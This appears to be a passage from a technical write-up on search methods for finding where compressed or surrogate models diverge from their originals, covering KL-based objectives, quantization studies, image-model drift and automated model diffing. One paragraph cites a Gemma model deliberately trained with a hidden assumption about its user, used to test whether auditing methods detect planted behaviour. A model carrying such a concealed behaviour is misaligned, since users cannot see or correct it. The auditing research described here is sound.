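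Each column shows which search did best on one measure. In this example, the search on next-token KL found texts with a higher continuation KL than the search that maximized continuation KL. That would suggest a problem with the continuation-KL search, such as noisy scores or too few candidates. It would not show that continuation KL is a poor measure of failure.

High scores in two columns aren't always independent evidence. Next-token KL at the end of the prompt is the first term in the continuation's KL, so one large value raises both. The judges' column doesn't show whether two searches found the same failures. If one search finds 30 kinds of real failure, another finds 35, and 25 are in both sets, together they find 40. The best reason to keep an objective is the number of failures that only its search finds.

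If every search finds a failure from every starting text, success rates can't show which objective is better, and compute per confirmed failure is a better measure. For example, DFLARE, the image search in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, always succeeded. The paper also reports that, for three pairs of original and compressed classifiers, the predicted label changed on at most 0.62% of images in standard test sets.

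### Distance from the original and task quality

The judges' column is needed because a surrogate can differ from its original without being worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* studied this in 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. For each copy, it measured mean forward KL from the uncompressed model on Wikipedia text and an average score on benchmarks that include coding, tool use and maths. It then computed rank correlations between the two, where −1 would mean that a copy closer to the original always scores higher.

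| Copies compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41) |
| Higher KL | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |
| Lower KL | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| At least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

KL is therefore useful for identifying badly damaged copies but is little help in choosing among good ones. Among the 17 Qwen copies with lower KL, KL varied sevenfold, from 0.008 to 0.058 nats, while scores stayed between 0.707 and 0.731. The copy with the best score had a KL of 0.050. Its publisher, ByteShape, employs some of the study's researchers. The result held for 14 versions of the measurement, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, perplexity, top-1 agreement and KL on replies only.

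The correlation of zero is weaker evidence of no relationship than it appears. The researchers set the KL cutoff so that the correlation below it would not be significant. Grouping copies by score avoids that choice, but scores within a group are nearly equal, so there is little variation for any measure to predict. The 95% interval for the correlation among Qwen copies with lower KL runs from −0.53 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

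To explain the pattern, the study splits answer flips into gains, where only the copy is right, and losses, where only the original is. If V of N answers flip and a share f of the flips are gains, then

Copy's score = original's score + V · (2f − 1) / N

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 18 gains and 30 losses give V = 48 and f = 0.375, so the score falls by 1.2 percentage points. With 24 gains and 24 losses, the same number of flips would leave the score unchanged.

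KL tracked V even among the copies closest to the original. Among those copies, its correlation with f was only −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, neither significant. Over all copies, the correlations were −0.70 and −0.86, because flips in badly damaged copies are mostly losses. According to the study, the task may also matter, because a small deviation in a maths solution can compound, whereas many different programs can solve the same coding problem.

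A further test compared individual prompts, which is closer to what a search does. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the typical KL of five Qwen copies was 8% to 22% higher on the problems they failed than on those they solved. The researchers then paired one copy with each of five others and looked at the problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower KL solved the problem in 42% to 49% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

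This test measures whether a copy fails, not whether it disagrees with the original. The original fails some of the same problems, so a copy can fail without disagreeing. The result is a reason not to use KL to find wrong answers, but it doesn't show how well KL finds individual prompts where the copy's answer differs from the original's.

Whether a gain counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the surrogate. Someone who deploys a compressed copy will welcome a gain, but someone who uses a replacement model to explain the original needs it to reproduce the original's mistakes, so for them a gain is as bad as a loss. A search for losses alone could start from questions that the original answers correctly and edit only the surrounding text, so that the right answer stays the same. Any flip is a loss as long as the original still answers correctly after the edits.

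Task scores can also mislead. On MMLU, the uncompressed Qwen model often began to reason when told to give only the answer choice, so the grader marked it wrong on many questions it seemed able to answer. Across the 28 copies, MMLU scores rose with KL (correlation 0.39), perhaps because compression weakened this tendency. The researchers left MMLU out of Qwen's average. Anyone who judges search results by task scores should also read a sample of the replies.

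### An internal objective for image models

The closest example of a search on internal differences comes from image generation. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares a text-to-image model with a version adapted to add a new subject or remove an unwanted one, to find other concepts that the change has damaged. Averages can miss such damage. One adaptation, SPM, barely changed the standard measures of image quality, but an image classifier built from the model's pictures lost up to 18.9 percentage points of accuracy on a single class.

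The search fills the blank in a template such as "A photo of a ...". A language model proposes the word, and the program adjusts a set of learned vectors at the start of that model's input so that its proposals score higher. The score compares cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each region of the picture:

D(x) = (1/S) · Σₛ Σₗ ‖ A_base − A_adapted ‖₁

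Here x is the prompt, A_base and A_adapted are the two models' maps at layer l, and s runs over S fixed patterns of starting noise. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Laria and colleagues ran the search 500 times per adapted model and kept the five words that came up most often. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with both models and compared the pictures.

The control experiment reversed the objective to find words with the smallest internal difference. The table gives two measures of how much the pictures differ. Similarity rises as the pictures become more alike, and perceptual distance falls.

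| Adaptation | Similarity: high-difference words | Similarity: low-difference words | Distance: high-difference words | Distance: low-difference words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM (removal) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ESD (removal) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Scissorhands (removal) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (addition) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (addition) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
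| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (addition) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

For SPM, the internal objective clearly separates words whose pictures changed from words whose pictures didn't. After SPM removed nudity, the words with large differences included "body" and "goddess", and those with small differences included "car" and "boat". For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the objective barely separates the two groups. After developers adapted that model to a particular car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" were among the top five words in both directions. The search may just have returned common words in that case. Laria and colleagues warn that Scissorhands damages the model so widely that the attention maps no longer point to particular concepts.

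Such a table is one row of the matrix, since it reports a search on an internal score and then output measures that the search did not use. The reversed search is a control that takes little compute and would also work for text. It would show whether an objective's highest and lowest scores lead to the same texts.

Much of the rest of the image method doesn't carry over to language models. Most language models have no picture regions for a word to influence, and their attention links tokens to earlier tokens. Both image models start from the same noise, which produces matching pictures to compare, while two written replies can stop corresponding after one different token. Laria and colleagues run only the first four steps of image generation because these fix the overall content. The first four tokens of a reply don't fix its overall content, and delayed drift begins after them. A search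 that edits a whole text also needs a fluency penalty to keep the text readable, unlike a template with one blank.

### Putting the differences into words

A search on text returns pairs of replies, and someone has to describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two ways to automate this. In the first method, a language model lists the differences between two replies to the same prompt. A program groups similar differences across prompts, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The second method runs all the replies through a separate language model with an SAE and picks out features that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's.

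The study then tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge model sees two replies in random order and decides which one fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. Frequency is the share of prompts to which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which it identifies the right model. Combining them into a net score hides important differences, because a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The hypothesis about harmful advice rarely applied but had an accuracy of 100%.

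The two methods were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how general their descriptions were. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the list-based method found that one version used tables to organize information, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. A direct count confirmed the difference, with tables in 0.7% of one version's replies and 13.9% of the other's. The more general description is usually more useful for naming failures.

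Neither method found the planted difference in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The behaviour appeared on questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, fewer than 7% of replies from either model showed this assumption. A method that describes replies can't detect a difference that the prompts never bring out, and a search over text might find better prompts. Models with planted differences would also be useful for comparing objectives, because researchers would know what each search should find.

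The judge also made mistakes. It labeled one travel tip with the words "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not a nearly identical tip, so people should check the important hypotheses.

Because the search chose the texts for their extreme scores, a failure that appears in half of them may be very rare in normal use. As a further precaution, the program could form hypotheses from one half of the texts, test them on the other half, and then measure how often the failures occur on ordinary prompts.

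### Combining objectives

The simplest combination uses a score that needs little compute to find candidate texts and one that needs more to confirm them. For example, a search might rank 76,800 candidates by next-token KL, then generate 20 continuations of 50 tokens from each model for the top 100. This adds 200,000 generated tokens, about 11% of the 1.84 million tokens that the search itself processes.

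*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tried a version of this on ordinary prompts. It ranked positions by the entropy-scaled KL described earlier, then sampled 20 short completions from each model at the top ones. At one position, all 20 completions from one version of Gemini opened an equation with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the other version used one. Sampling confirmed that the models disagreed consistently there, but only about formatting. This second step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover an important failure that the initial score ranked too low to be sampled.

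Delayed drift is the failure this arrangement is most likely to miss, because the models agree at the position where the low-compute score compares them. Running the compute-heavy test on a random sample of low-scoring candidates would estimate how many failures the score misses. If 3 of 100 sampled texts were real failures, the score would have missed roughly 2,300 more among the other 76,700 candidates.

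One way to combine several objectives is to score each text by its lowest percentile across them, so that a text ranks high only if it is extreme by every measure. This is preferable to adding the scores, because a huge internal error alone can give a text a high total, and the weights are hard to justify when the units differ. However, taking the lowest percentile discards any failure that only one objective detects.

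A search can keep the best texts under each objective separately. The loop of Thompson and colleagues already keeps eight texts, one for each value of λ. It could instead keep two for each of four objectives, one with a strict fluency limit and one with a loose limit. The search might then modify a text that scores well on internal error into one that produces a failure in the output. However, it would have to compute every score for every candidate, including the scores that take the most compute.

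A more general rule keeps a text unless another text beats it on every score. As objectives are added, the rule starts to keep too many texts. Of 256 candidates, it keeps about six on average with two unrelated scores and about 44 with four, so it guides the search much less. Real scores are correlated, which would reduce these numbers.

### The case for a single objective

Testing a surrogate under more objectives raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a good surrogate has a 5% chance of exceeding the alarm threshold under any one objective. With four independent objectives, the chance of at least one alarm is 19%. With five settings for each objective, it rises to 64% if all 20 scores are independent. A researcher who reported only the worst score would then reject most good surrogates. Reporting only the best score could let almost any bad surrogate pass.

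Different measures can reverse the ranking of two surrogates, as they did for transcoders and sparsified neurons in Gemma 3, so it is tempting to choose the measure that favors a preferred surrogate. Using a single objective with fixed settings prevents this and makes results comparable over time. If a developer runs the same search with the same budget on each new version of a student, a lower maximum divergence is some evidence of improvement. The maxima are hard to compare if the objective changes between versions.

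The main objection is that developers can train a surrogate against any fixed objective. A surrogate trained to keep next-token KL low should do well in a search that maximizes next-token KL, even if its longer replies drift from the model's or its internal errors are large. The other scores are still needed as checks, but they don't all have to guide a search.

To guard against selective reporting, researchers could reasonably name one main objective before the search starts, along with its settings, its budget and the number of texts the judges will read. The program then computes every other score for the texts it returns, and the researchers report all the scores, including null results. If Felicio's test on code had not recorded its predictions in advance, a report could have mentioned that the total-variation ratio held and left out the three predictions about KL that failed.
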